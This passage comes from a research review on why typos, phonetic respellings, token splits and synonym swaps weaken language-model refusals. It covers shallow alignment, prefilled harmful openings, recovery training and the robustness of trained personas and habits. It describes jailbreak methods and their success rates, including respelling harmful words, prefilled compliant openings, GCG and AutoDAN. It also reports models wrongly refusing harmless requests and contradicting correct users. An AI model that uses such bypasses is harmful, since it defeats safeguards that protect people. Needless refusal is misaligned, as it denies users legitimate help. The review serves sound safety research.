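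This depends on the model recognising retokenised text, which it learns to do during pretraining. In another test in the paper, OLMo 2 7B read a retokenised passage and then predicted the same passage in its canonical form. Its average uncertainty fell to about 0.06 nats (a unit of information) per token, from about 2.5 without the earlier copy. The model could evidently match the two versions almost perfectly, and this ability grew during pretraining.

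These stage comparisons count against two broad versions of the hypothesis. Models fine-tuned on canonical splits still answered fluently when prompts were split into single characters, which counts against the version in which fine-tuned behaviour works only on input that resembles the fine-tuning examples. The models that complied with retokenised requests also gave answers specific enough to earn substantial scores, whereas a base model given such input often writes near-nonsense. They had lost some of their refusals but kept their assistant behaviour, which counts against the version in which unusual input makes a model behave like its base model.

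Fluency and refusal come from the same stage of training, but fluency carries over much better, possibly because every training example requires it, whatever the prompt contains. Refusal depends on the model first detecting something in the request, and an unusual token split could weaken that detection without affecting fluency. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

### What happens to respelled words

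Aswal and Jaiswal looked inside Llama 3 8B to find out why it complied with Hindi-English requests that spelled sensitive words by sound. They first used an attribution method, which estimates how much each token of the prompt contributes to a particular reply, in this case a refusal. A high score means the token pushed the model towards refusing.

In one English prompt, the words "hate", "speech" and "discrimination" had high scores from the input up to the 8th layer, and "hate" and "speech" kept them up to the 16th. The code-mixed version gave a similar result because it kept those words in English. The phonetic version replaced "hate" with "haet", which split into the tokens "ha" and "et", and "discrimination" with a Hindi word that split into five tokens. None of these tokens had a high score. The researchers report similar patterns in other prompts and conclude that splitting the sensitive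 words stops them from triggering refusal.

This evidence is suggestive, but there are three reasons for caution:

- **Selection:** The researchers analysed a small set of prompts that they had picked because respelling worked on them. A comparison with respelled prompts that the model still refused would show whether low scores really go with compliance.
- **The cut-off:** They left out every token with a score between −0.2 and 0.2. If a word with a score of 0.6 splits into five pieces that contribute equally, each has a score of 0.12. All five disappear from the results, although their total contribution is unchanged.
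- **Translation:** "Discrimination" was translated as well as split, so the lower score may have more to do with Hindi than with tokens.

For each layer, the researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to separate harmful from harmless English prompts. They tested the probes on phonetic prompts without further training. On English prompts, the probes were about 99% accurate in every layer. On phonetic prompts, accuracy began near 50%, which is chance, and rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17. It then fell, and was near 50% again from layer 24 to the last layer, layer 32.

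The middle layers seem to represent harmful phonetic requests much as they do harmful English ones. The researchers infer that the later layers, which other work links to refusal, depend more on the form of the text. This fits their behavioural finding that the model understood the requests it failed to refuse.

The later layers may still hold the information despite the collapse, because a probe compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, a probe with a threshold of 0 might give harmful English prompts a score of 2 and harmless ones −2. If phonetic spelling adds 3 to every score, the harmful prompts get 5 and the harmless ones get 1. The probe then labels everything harmful and is right half the time, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Training a new probe on the later layers with phonetic prompts would distinguish such a shift from a real loss.

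The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise topics rather than harm. The phonetic prompts also contained more Hindi as well as odd spellings, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

### Repairing the later layers

Probes show what information is present but not whether it affects behaviour, so Aswal and Jaiswal tried to repair the later layers. They froze the model up to layer 17 and trained layers 18 to 32 to treat a phonetic prompt like its English counterpart. The training minimised

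L = α × L_align + β × L_distill

with α and β both set to 1. The first term compares the average internal states for the two prompts in each trained layer:

L_align = average over layers of [ 1 − cos(h_English, h_phonetic) ]

The first term is 0 when the two states point in the same direction. The second term penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts. The English probabilities were held fixed, so the phonetic ones had to move towards them. The training used no refusal examples written for phonetic text. If the model refused the English version, it learned to give the same response to the phonetic one.

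After three epochs (passes through the training data), the English-trained probes in the later layers were between 90% and 99% accurate on phonetic prompts. The researchers then tested the model on 521 AdvBench requests that other fine-tuned models had converted to phonetic form. The attack success rate fell from 0.46 to 0.22, while the share of non-refusals that addressed the request fell only slightly, from 94% to 91%.

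The repair shows that the frozen layers already provided enough information to support many more refusals. Training the later layers could not have restored the meaning of the sensitive words if the early layers had lost it. This is good evidence that poor comprehension was not the main cause of the failures that the repair fixed.

This result is weaker evidence about where the fault began, because training about half of a model's layers can compensate for a problem that started elsewhere. To show that the later layers are the source, an experimenter would need to train an earlier block of similar size and find that it helps less. The improved probe results add little evidence, because the first term of the training objective directly pushes the two internal states together.

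The repair doesn't show which account is right either. Like other training on misspelled text, it could widen coverage or just teach the model that "haet" is another form of a familiar cue. The attack success rate would also fall if the model had learned to refuse anything in this style, so the result needs a matching test on harmless phonetic requests.

About half of the successful attacks still worked after the repair. Some may have worked because the automatic conversion occasionally corrupted words at random, which produced spellings unlike those a person would write.

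### Replacing one word with a synonym

Misspelling an alarming word removes the cue but also makes the word unfamiliar. Replacing the word with a synonym removes the cue and keeps the text correctly spelled, so it tests the surface-cue account more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on both harmful requests and harmless ones that models refuse by mistake.

For each harmful request, researchers identified the word that contributed most to refusal in one model, Qwen3.5 4B. This was usually the word that named the harm. They replaced it with a synonym that had no association with harm and tested the same altered requests on all eight models. The refusal rate fell in every model, by 8 to 23 percentage points. So part of these models' refusal depends on wording, even when the request is harmful.

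The effect on harm was much smaller. A separate judge found that the harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04, so many replies that were no longer refusals were not very harmful. The synonyms may have made some requests milder. Only language models, not human annotators, checked that the meaning was unchanged. About a quarter of the requests had no suitable synonym, since the synonyms of words such as "bomb" carry the same association. The results therefore leave out many of the requests in which wording and harm are hardest to separate.

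Adding strongly alarming words to harmless prompts raised refusal by Qwen3.5 4B by 37 points, much more than replacing an alarming word lowered it. However, the increase is less convincing evidence for surface cues than the decrease. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to what it took to be a different and more worrying question.

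Alarming words affect refusal, and so do words that name a literary style, which lowered it on both harmful and harmless prompts. Words the researchers had expected to be reassuring, such as educational or professional terms, did not lower refusal.

### Where a trigger word takes effect

Zhang and colleagues also measured what an alarming word does to the internal state. They added 24 such words to 96 prompts, and for comparison added a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden" in place of "bomb". Just before the reply begins, they recorded the difference D between the two internal states and divided it into four parts:

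D = μ + A + B + I

Here μ is the part common to all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I depends on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5 4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the difference, twice as much as B. Different alarming words therefore push the model in broadly the same direction.

The researchers tested whether this direction causes refusal by adding it to the internal state or subtracting it. Subtracting 1.5 times the common part cancelled 41% to 92% of the refusal caused by an added word, depending on the model. Adding the same amount to prompts without the word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is stronger evidence than the phonetic study's attribution scores because the researchers changed the internal state and saw refusal change with it.

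In Qwen3.5 4B, the effect on refusal appears after the model reads the word. At the word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and it barely predicted refusal. The part shared across words became larger than the word-specific part only at the position just before the reply, from layer 12 onwards. The feed-forward parts of the later layers, which process each position separately, produced 73% of the shift.

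This sequence resembles the one in the phonetic study, where representations matched in the middle layers and diverged in later ones. Together, the two studies suggest that a model first processes a word's meaning and only later uses that meaning to determine whether to refuse. The resemblance is only suggestive because the studies used different models and changes to the text. Zhang and colleagues did not misspell the words, so they did not measure whether a typo weakens the common shift.

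They also did not show that safety training creates the sensitivity. Xue and colleagues come closer to showing this, because their Llama 3 model rarely refused the harmless remainders of its training requests before refusal training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of the remainders and 96% of the most distant paraphrases. When the training data also contained ordinary answers, it refused only 45% of those paraphrases, so how widely a cue triggers refusal depends heavily on the rest of the data.

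The internal states of a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals showed a similar pattern. Ordinary harmless questions that the model refused produced states closer to those of the harmless remainders than the questions it answered did. This suggests that the cues include broader patterns of meaning as well as single words. If so, a typo in one word would often leave enough of the pattern to trigger a refusal.

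### Harmful content compared with alarming words

The two-by-two test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* separates harmful content from alarming words and also shows how much each matters. Each of its four groups contained 120 existing prompts, and a fixed list defined the alarming words. The table gives the refusal rates for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the average score from a harm probe, on a scale from 0 to 1.

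| Prompts | Refusal rate | Harm probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

In a logistic regression that predicts refusal from the two factors, harmful content had a weight of 5.12 and alarming words had a weight of 2.20. These weights are in log-odds, so harmful content multiplies the odds of refusal by about 170 and alarming words multiply them by about 9. Harmful content clearly has the larger effect, but both numbers are imprecise.

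The model refused every harmful prompt, so a larger weight for harm always fits the data better. The value of 5.12 must therefore come from some constraint on the fitting procedure. The 100% refusal rate could also hide an effect of alarming words on harmful prompts, because the rate can't go any higher.

The weight for alarming words is probably too high. All the harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, a set written to sound harmful, and all those without came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The 51-point difference therefore also reflects any other differences between the two sets. The harmful prompts don't have this problem, since those with and without alarming words all came from AdvBench.

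A second run with SmolLM2 1.7B avoided the ceiling because this model refuses far fewer requests. The weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words. The refusal rate for harmful prompts was only 7 percentage points higher with alarming words than without them, and with 120 prompts in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

The synonym experiment found a clearer effect than the two-by-two test, probably because it replaced the word measured as most influential in each request in Qwen3.5 4B. The two-by-two test used a fixed word list, and harmful requests without those words may still contain other cues. It also compared different requests, while the synonym experiment changed one word within the same request.

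The results are compatible if harmful content contributes most to refusal and particular words add a smaller amount. The model would then still refuse a request far above the refusal threshold if a cue word were lost, but might not refuse a borderline one. This explanation combines the surface-cue account with the idea of a narrow margin. It also suggests that random typos flip few decisions because they must hit an influential word in a request already near the threshold.

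## Whether safety training reaches beyond the first words of a reply

In at least one small model, the internal signal for refusal forms just before the reply begins. If safety training changes little after that point, a small perturbation could undo it by changing only the first few words of the reply. There is good evidence that safety training mainly affects those words, but researchers have barely tested whether typos and similar changes undo safety training in this way.

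### How an opening constrains what follows

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request x and the reply so far. It then picks a token, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply y is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

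The model can't change a token it has already generated. In ordinary text, "I cannot" usually leads to a refusal and "Sure, here is" usually leads to help, so a model trained to predict text tends to refuse after the first opening and help after the second.

To find where in a reply fine-tuning has changed a model, researchers give the fine-tuned model and its base model the same request and the same partial reply. They then compare the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

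KL = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log[ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p comes from the fine-tuned model and q from the base model. The value is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. Computing it at every position gives the per-token KL divergence.

The next table shows an invented example with a two-token reply and two options for each token.

| Position | Options | Fine-tuned model | Base model | KL (nats) |
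|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Refuse / comply | 95% / 5% | 30% / 70% | 0.96 |
| Second token, after a compliant first token | Turn back / continue | 15% / 85% | 10% / 90% | 0.01 |

The first value is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96. The fine-tuned model looks safe because it completes a harmful reply only 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% of the time, compared with 63% for the base model. But nearly all the change is in the first token. If anything makes the reply start with a compliant token, the fine-tuned model completes the harmful reply 85% of the time.

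### The evidence for shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The idea is related to the superficial alignment hypothesis but more specific. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. The KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token predictions was much higher over the first few tokens of those answers than later on.

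The researchers also tested whether starting a reply with a refusal makes models without safety training give fewer harmful answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its reply with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the same two openings lowered the rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%, respectively. A base model can therefore look almost as safe as a chat model if its reply starts with a few words of refusal. The Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

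Supplying the start of a harmful answer had the opposite effect. The Llama 2 chat model complied with almost none of the plain requests, but it gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when its reply began with 5 harmful tokens and in 57.0% when it began with 40. The rate had nearly levelled off by 40 tokens, and the model still avoided giving a harmful answer in the other 43% of cases, so safety training had some effect beyond the first words.

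Shallow alignment may also explain why repeating an unaltered request can produce a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tried a range of sampling settings on the same requests and got harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. If safety depends largely on the first token of the reply, sampling one bad token there may be enough. This would give the null account a mechanism, since the narrow margin would lie at the start of the reply.

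### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues point out that neither common training method does much to train a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies rarely begin to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

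Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example reply, and the update shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict much of the rest. If it gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of those probabilities is at most

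C × √(2ε)

at the start of training, where C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its token scores. For ε = 0.005 this is a tenth of C. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C itself, which is too loose to show that late updates are small. The measurements support the general idea, but not the near-certainty that the proof assumes.

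*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive training signal from many parts of the reply, while a late token contributes mainly to its own prediction. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that the shallow depth of safety training is only part of the problem. In their tests, inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could turn the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. The model tends to continue in the direction of the most recent text.

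### Training on replies that turn back

If models rarely see a reply change course, one remedy is to train them on examples. Qi and colleagues built 256 safety examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse directly after the request. The other half of the time, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions, paired with the model's earlier replies to change its ordinary behaviour as little as possible.

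The table shows how the training affected attack success rates for the Llama 2 chat model on the same 330 requests. GCG, the attack in the last row, adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

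The KL divergence also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, so the change did extend beyond the first words. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The last row is the most relevant to altered inputs, because that attack doesn't edit the reply. But its string is chosen specifically to make a compliant opening likely, so the attack depends on the opening far more directly than a random typo does. Half the safety examples were ordinary refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

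*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes a similar method from about the same time. Both methods put part of a harmful answer before the refusal, but this one adds a second training objective that teaches the model to switch to refusing at every position in the harmful answer.

### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful data also changes the first few tokens most. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. To test whether protecting the opening would prevent this, they replaced the usual training loss with

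sum over t of −(2/β_t) × log σ( β_t × log[ π_new(y_t) / π_old(y_t) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original chat model give to token t, after the same request and partial reply. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the update for each token by

w_t = 2σ( β_t × log[ π_old(y_t) / π_new(y_t) ] )

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token's probability rises above its original value. A larger β_t makes it fall faster. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens and 0.89 if it comes later.

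After training on the 100 harmful examples, the Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. Gemma's rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained loss also helped when the training data was harmless. Training Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised its attack success rate to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only 3.2% with the constrained one, and the summaries were almost as good. On maths problems, the constraint lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about 4 points but did not lower Gemma's.

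These results are strong evidence that the opening tokens matter for safety. But they concern changes to the model's weights, and the constraint does nothing to stop an altered request from changing those tokens.

### How deep recovery training reaches

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer harmful openings. After 25 harmful tokens, chat models that had refused nearly all AdvBench requests refused fewer than 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but still refused less than 25% of requests after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently.

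Recovery training helped, but its effect weakened as the harmful opening got longer. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 9B model with this training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the same model without it refused at most 1.3%. If the training followed Qi and colleagues' recipe, which uses at most 100 harmful tokens per example, the effect carried over to openings five times as long as the longest in training. But it was easy to undo, as fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

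Any-Depth Alignment does not change the model's weights. At regular intervals during a reply, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the reply if they contain a refusal. After 500 harmful tokens, this restored the refusal rate to between 79% and 94% in Gemma 2 and to over 95% in Claude Sonnet 4.

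A second version applies a linear probe to the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It detected nearly all the harmful replies at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens. The models evidently still held information that the reply was harmful while they continued to write it. Harm was also still detectable in the middle layers of a model that complied with Hindi-English requests spelled by sound. But the probe at the marker could draw on the harmful answer as well as the request, and recognising a harmful answer may be much easier than recognising a harmful request whose key words contain typos.

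### ShallowDefend: a decision before the reply

Developers could make use of the opening's strong influence. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to begin every turn with a short assessment of what the user wants, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and then write the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. In one version, a simple rule can check the decision because the researchers know in advance which conversations are harmful.

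The tests used five sets of conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. With the rule-based reward, the method raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. The new format without the training raised it only to 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively.

Most of the effect on safety came from the model's decision. When the researchers removed the decision but kept the assessment, safety fell on all five sets, and on conversations written by human testers it fell below the original model's level. Replacing the decision with its opposite also made some replies safer and others less safe.

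However, the trained models refused many more harmless requests. On XSB, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, Llama's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen3's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to accept when both models refused more than half of these requests.

The training still acts mainly on an early part of the output. The KL divergence from the same model with the new format but no training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The assessment gives the model more text in which to work out what a misspelled request means. But if a typo makes the assessment wrong, the rest of the reply will probably follow the wrong decision. The tests did not include typos.

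### Openings that differ only in punctuation

A small change to the opening of a reply can greatly change how often the Olmo 3 base model gives harmful answers. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 200 unsafe requests from XSTest. When they started the reply with "Okay" and a comma, the model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time. When they started it with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay", the rate on the same requests was 0.2%. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse harmless requests as well as unsafe ones.

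Wang and colleagues trace such effects to associations in the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo 3's training. They repeated part of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. When the model's reply began with "Chicken" after the full stop and blank line, its accuracy on a maths test was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. They did not edit refusal data in this way, so it is still an inference that the same explanation applies to refusal.

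Other kinds of training can also act mostly on the opening of a reply. Reinforcement learning on maths changed Olmo 3's next-token probabilities most at the first two positions. It raised accuracy on a maths test from 42% to 75%, but supplying two opening tokens to the base model without this training raised it to 78%. The effect varies between models, and the researchers found no opening that worked this way for maths in Llama 3.1 8B.

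The first words of a reply also affect refusal in finished reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using a direction in the internal state linked to refusal. The refusal signal was fairly similar in both while they read a harmful request, but in the reasoning model it dropped at the first token it wrote, usually a word like "Okay". Replacing that token with a safety-related word such as "Safety" lowered the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

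However, the size of the drop doesn't predict safety very well. The 7-billion-parameter model had the smallest drop relative to its partner but the higher attack success rate.

### From the reply back to the request

Shallow alignment offers a simple explanation of why typos might get past safety training. A typo could leave the meaning of a request clear and still lead the model to comply by making a compliant first token more likely, since the model tends to continue what it has started.

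The flaw in this inference is that it assumes typos affect the first token. Leaving aside replies that start with a refusal and then comply, the probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Shallow alignment means that the second factor is high, but we can't tell from that how much a typo changes the first factor. The table uses invented numbers to distinguish the possibilities. Each cell gives the probability for the clean request, then for the same request with typos.

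| Model | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, typos have no effect | 1% → 1% | 85% → 85% | 0.9% → 0.9% |
| Shallow, typos affect the opening | 1% → 20% | 85% → 85% | 0.9% → 17% |
| Deep, typos affect only the opening | 1% → 20% | 5% → 5% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Deep, typos hide the harm throughout | 1% → 20% | 5% → 85% | 0.05% → 17% |

A model whose safety training reaches beyond the first words of a reply can still be fragile to typos if its ability to return to refusing partway through also depends on recognising the misspelled words. It is also possible for a model to be robust to typos when its safety training affects only those first words.

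David and colleagues used harmless prompts to measure how much of a typo's effect reaches the start of the reply. A neighbouring-key typo turned the direction of the internal state at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the final state by 4.7°, compared with an average of 34.6° between unrelated prompts. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4°. The effects of several typos also added up. One early typo should therefore rarely change the opening of the reply, while many typos, or a change at the end of the message, could do so more easily. Consistent with this, refusal decisions in their tests changed much more often under heavy noise than under light noise.

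*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three jailbreak attacks on four models and tracked the difference between each model's scores for typical compliant words and typical refusing words. Averaged over the first five tokens, this difference separated successful attacks from failed ones moderately well (an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In seven of the twelve combinations of model and attack, successful attacks had a reliably distinct pattern. The shift was larger before the first token in three of these and larger during the reply in four. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal completely, while others weaken it after it appears. So an altered request that succeeds does not always have its main effect on the first token.

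In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) compared a model's first-token probabilities for a plain harmful request, which it refused, and a jailbreak version, which it answered. They then copied features of the model's internal state from the plain request into the jailbreak version, choosing those that would bring the two sets of probabilities closest together. In a Llama model, about six such changes were enough on average to restore refusal. In earlier layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the request itself. These results link the request to the opening of the reply and then to refusal, but only for jailbreaks.

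If the opening is the main weakness, improving what happens after it should also protect against altered requests, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested recovery training against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request. It succeeded on 94% of requests to Gemma 2 with recovery training and 92% without it. Recovery training did help Llama 2 against attacks on the request, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Yang and colleagues gave their reasoning models a learned opening token, which cut the attack success rate on plain requests to below 5%, but about a quarter of the jailbreak prompts in one collection still worked. They suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing whether the model classifies the request as harmful. That would correspond to the last row of the table, in which a deeper refusal doesn't help because the model no longer detects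 the harm.

Swapping the openings of replies could test directly whether typos undo refusals by changing the first few tokens. The experiment would need pairs of requests where the model refuses the clean version and complies with the misspelled one. The experimenter would start the reply to the misspelled request with the first few tokens of the refusal, and the reply to the clean request with the first few tokens of the compliant reply. If each reply then continued to refuse or comply as it began, the typos would be acting through the first tokens. If the model still complied with the misspelled request after a refusing start, the typos would also be affecting later tokens.

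A training experiment could then test whether extending safety training further into the reply helps. One copy of a model would train on recovery examples and another on the same number of ordinary refusals. If the opening of the reply is the weak point, the first copy should comply with fewer misspelled harmful requests, even though neither copy trained on misspelled text. Testing both copies on harmless misspelled questions would show whether they understand such text equally well.

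Nobody appears to have published either experiment for typos, dialect or unusual token splits. Swapping the openings requires only an open model and a set of decisions that typos have flipped. Flips towards compliance were rare in David and colleagues' tests, so collecting enough of them would take a few thousand pairs.

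## Whether personas, implanted beliefs and other trained behaviour are equally fragile

Most of the evidence on small perturbations concerns refusal, which may be an unusual kind of trained behaviour. If small changes to the input undo fine-tuned behaviour in general, they should also undo personas, implanted facts and habits that developers never meant to train. Several of these have held up well, but the changes tested were quite different from typos.

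### Accidental habits that survive rewording

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies habits that models learn by accident from fine-tuning data. Developers assemble this data from many smaller datasets, and a model can learn coincidental patterns in them. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and then gives 13 as the correct answer.

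The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that trigger such habits in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They looked for five behaviours in inappropriate contexts, such as contradicting a user who is right, writing code nobody asked for or refusing a harmless request. To check that the failures were systematic, they took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every rewording, or 90,000 replies per search. The unwanted behaviour generally appeared in tens of percent of replies, except for misplaced mathematical reasoning, which was already rare with the original prompts. Rewording lowered the rate only slightly.

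The commercial models' training data is secret, so their link to fine-tuning is only inferred. The evidence is stronger for Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of its training examples correct questions that credit an invention to the wrong person. Tülu 3 also rejects true credits in the same format, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these corrections, or added examples that accept true credits, the tendency to reject true ones weakened.

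### How the search affects the result

The 45 prompts were the most successful ones from each search, which biases the test in two ways. A prompt may rank highly because of its subject, which rewording preserves, or because of a lucky choice of words, which rewording removes. If the selected prompts trigger the habit at an average rate s, and all candidate prompts do so at an average rate m, the expected rate after rewording is roughly

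m + r × (s − m)

where r is the correlation between a prompt's rate before and after rewording. Suppose m is 5% and s is 50%. The expected rate after rewording is then about 46% if r is 0.9, but only 28% if r is 0.5. Selection should therefore have exaggerated the effect of rewording, so the marginal drop is good evidence that these habits don't depend on exact wording.

However, the search is also biased towards strong habits, because a habit that appears rarely, or only under one phrasing, is unlikely to produce a top prompt. The test can refute the rule that fine-tuned behaviour fails whenever the form of the input changes, since a few counterexamples are enough, but it can't show what share of fine-tuned behaviour is robust.

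Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in 60 different ways, some differing by as little as a typo, and repeated each version 20 times. The model always denied the sum in 33 versions and never denied it in 16. The denial rate stayed at 100% with a lower-case first letter, an extra space or a missing question mark, but fell to 0% with brackets around "2+5". "Is it correct that" gave 100% and "Is it true that" gave 0%. The researchers found no clear pattern. The habit evidently depends on the form of the question but not on how clean it is, since brackets remove it and careless punctuation does not. This fits the surface-cue account better than the coverage account.

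Added context weakened the habits more consistently. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if they were examples of the same habit. The system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models also greatly reduced the failures. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 learned the habit for short, isolated questions but not for the same questions within a longer context, which extends the coverage account to added context.

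A change of form can also trigger a trained habit. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, prompts often contain LaTeX, a typesetting language, and replies often use the Python module sympy. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems increased the model's use of sympy by 50%. The model's accuracy fell because it could not run the code and often invented the output.

### Personas and instructions to drop them

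In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving, into three small open models. They began with preference training (distillation), in which a larger model played the persona to produce the preferred replies and the small model's ordinary replies were the rejected ones. They then had the small model write 12,000 transcripts, consisting of reflections on its own character and conversations with itself, and trained it on them.

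To test how deep the personas went, the researchers collected replies to 500 prompts, then repeated the prompts with each of eight added instructions to drop any role and answer naturally. They trained a separate classifier on replies to the unaltered prompts and used it to identify the persona behind each new reply. If a model had gone back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, the classifier should have done badly.

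The researchers compared character training with two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged: a system prompt describing the persona, and activation steering, which adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's internal state while it writes. Personas set by a system prompt often broke, while steering was much more robust in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuned personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and the full training did better than distillation alone. An automated judge also found replies from character training more coherent than those from steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

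In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice and the fine-tuned model wrote the next. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 means no errors, indicates how often the persona returned.

| Model | Distillation only | Full character training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Refusal might recover just as well in this test, although a few harmful words at the start of a reply often lead a model to continue the harmful reply. The fine-tuned model began a new turn here, and Any-Depth Alignment restored refusals by inserting the marker that opens a new turn.

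The scores may also overstate how much of each persona survived. The classifier's only options were the 11 personas, with none for an ordinary assistant, so a faint trace of sarcasm could be enough for a correct answer. *EduPersona* (2025) gives some further support for persistence. Models fine-tuned to play students kept their traits over a ten-turn classroom conversation after the explicit persona prompts were gone.

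### Facts implanted by further training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can absorb a false fact. They implanted 24 such facts, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible.
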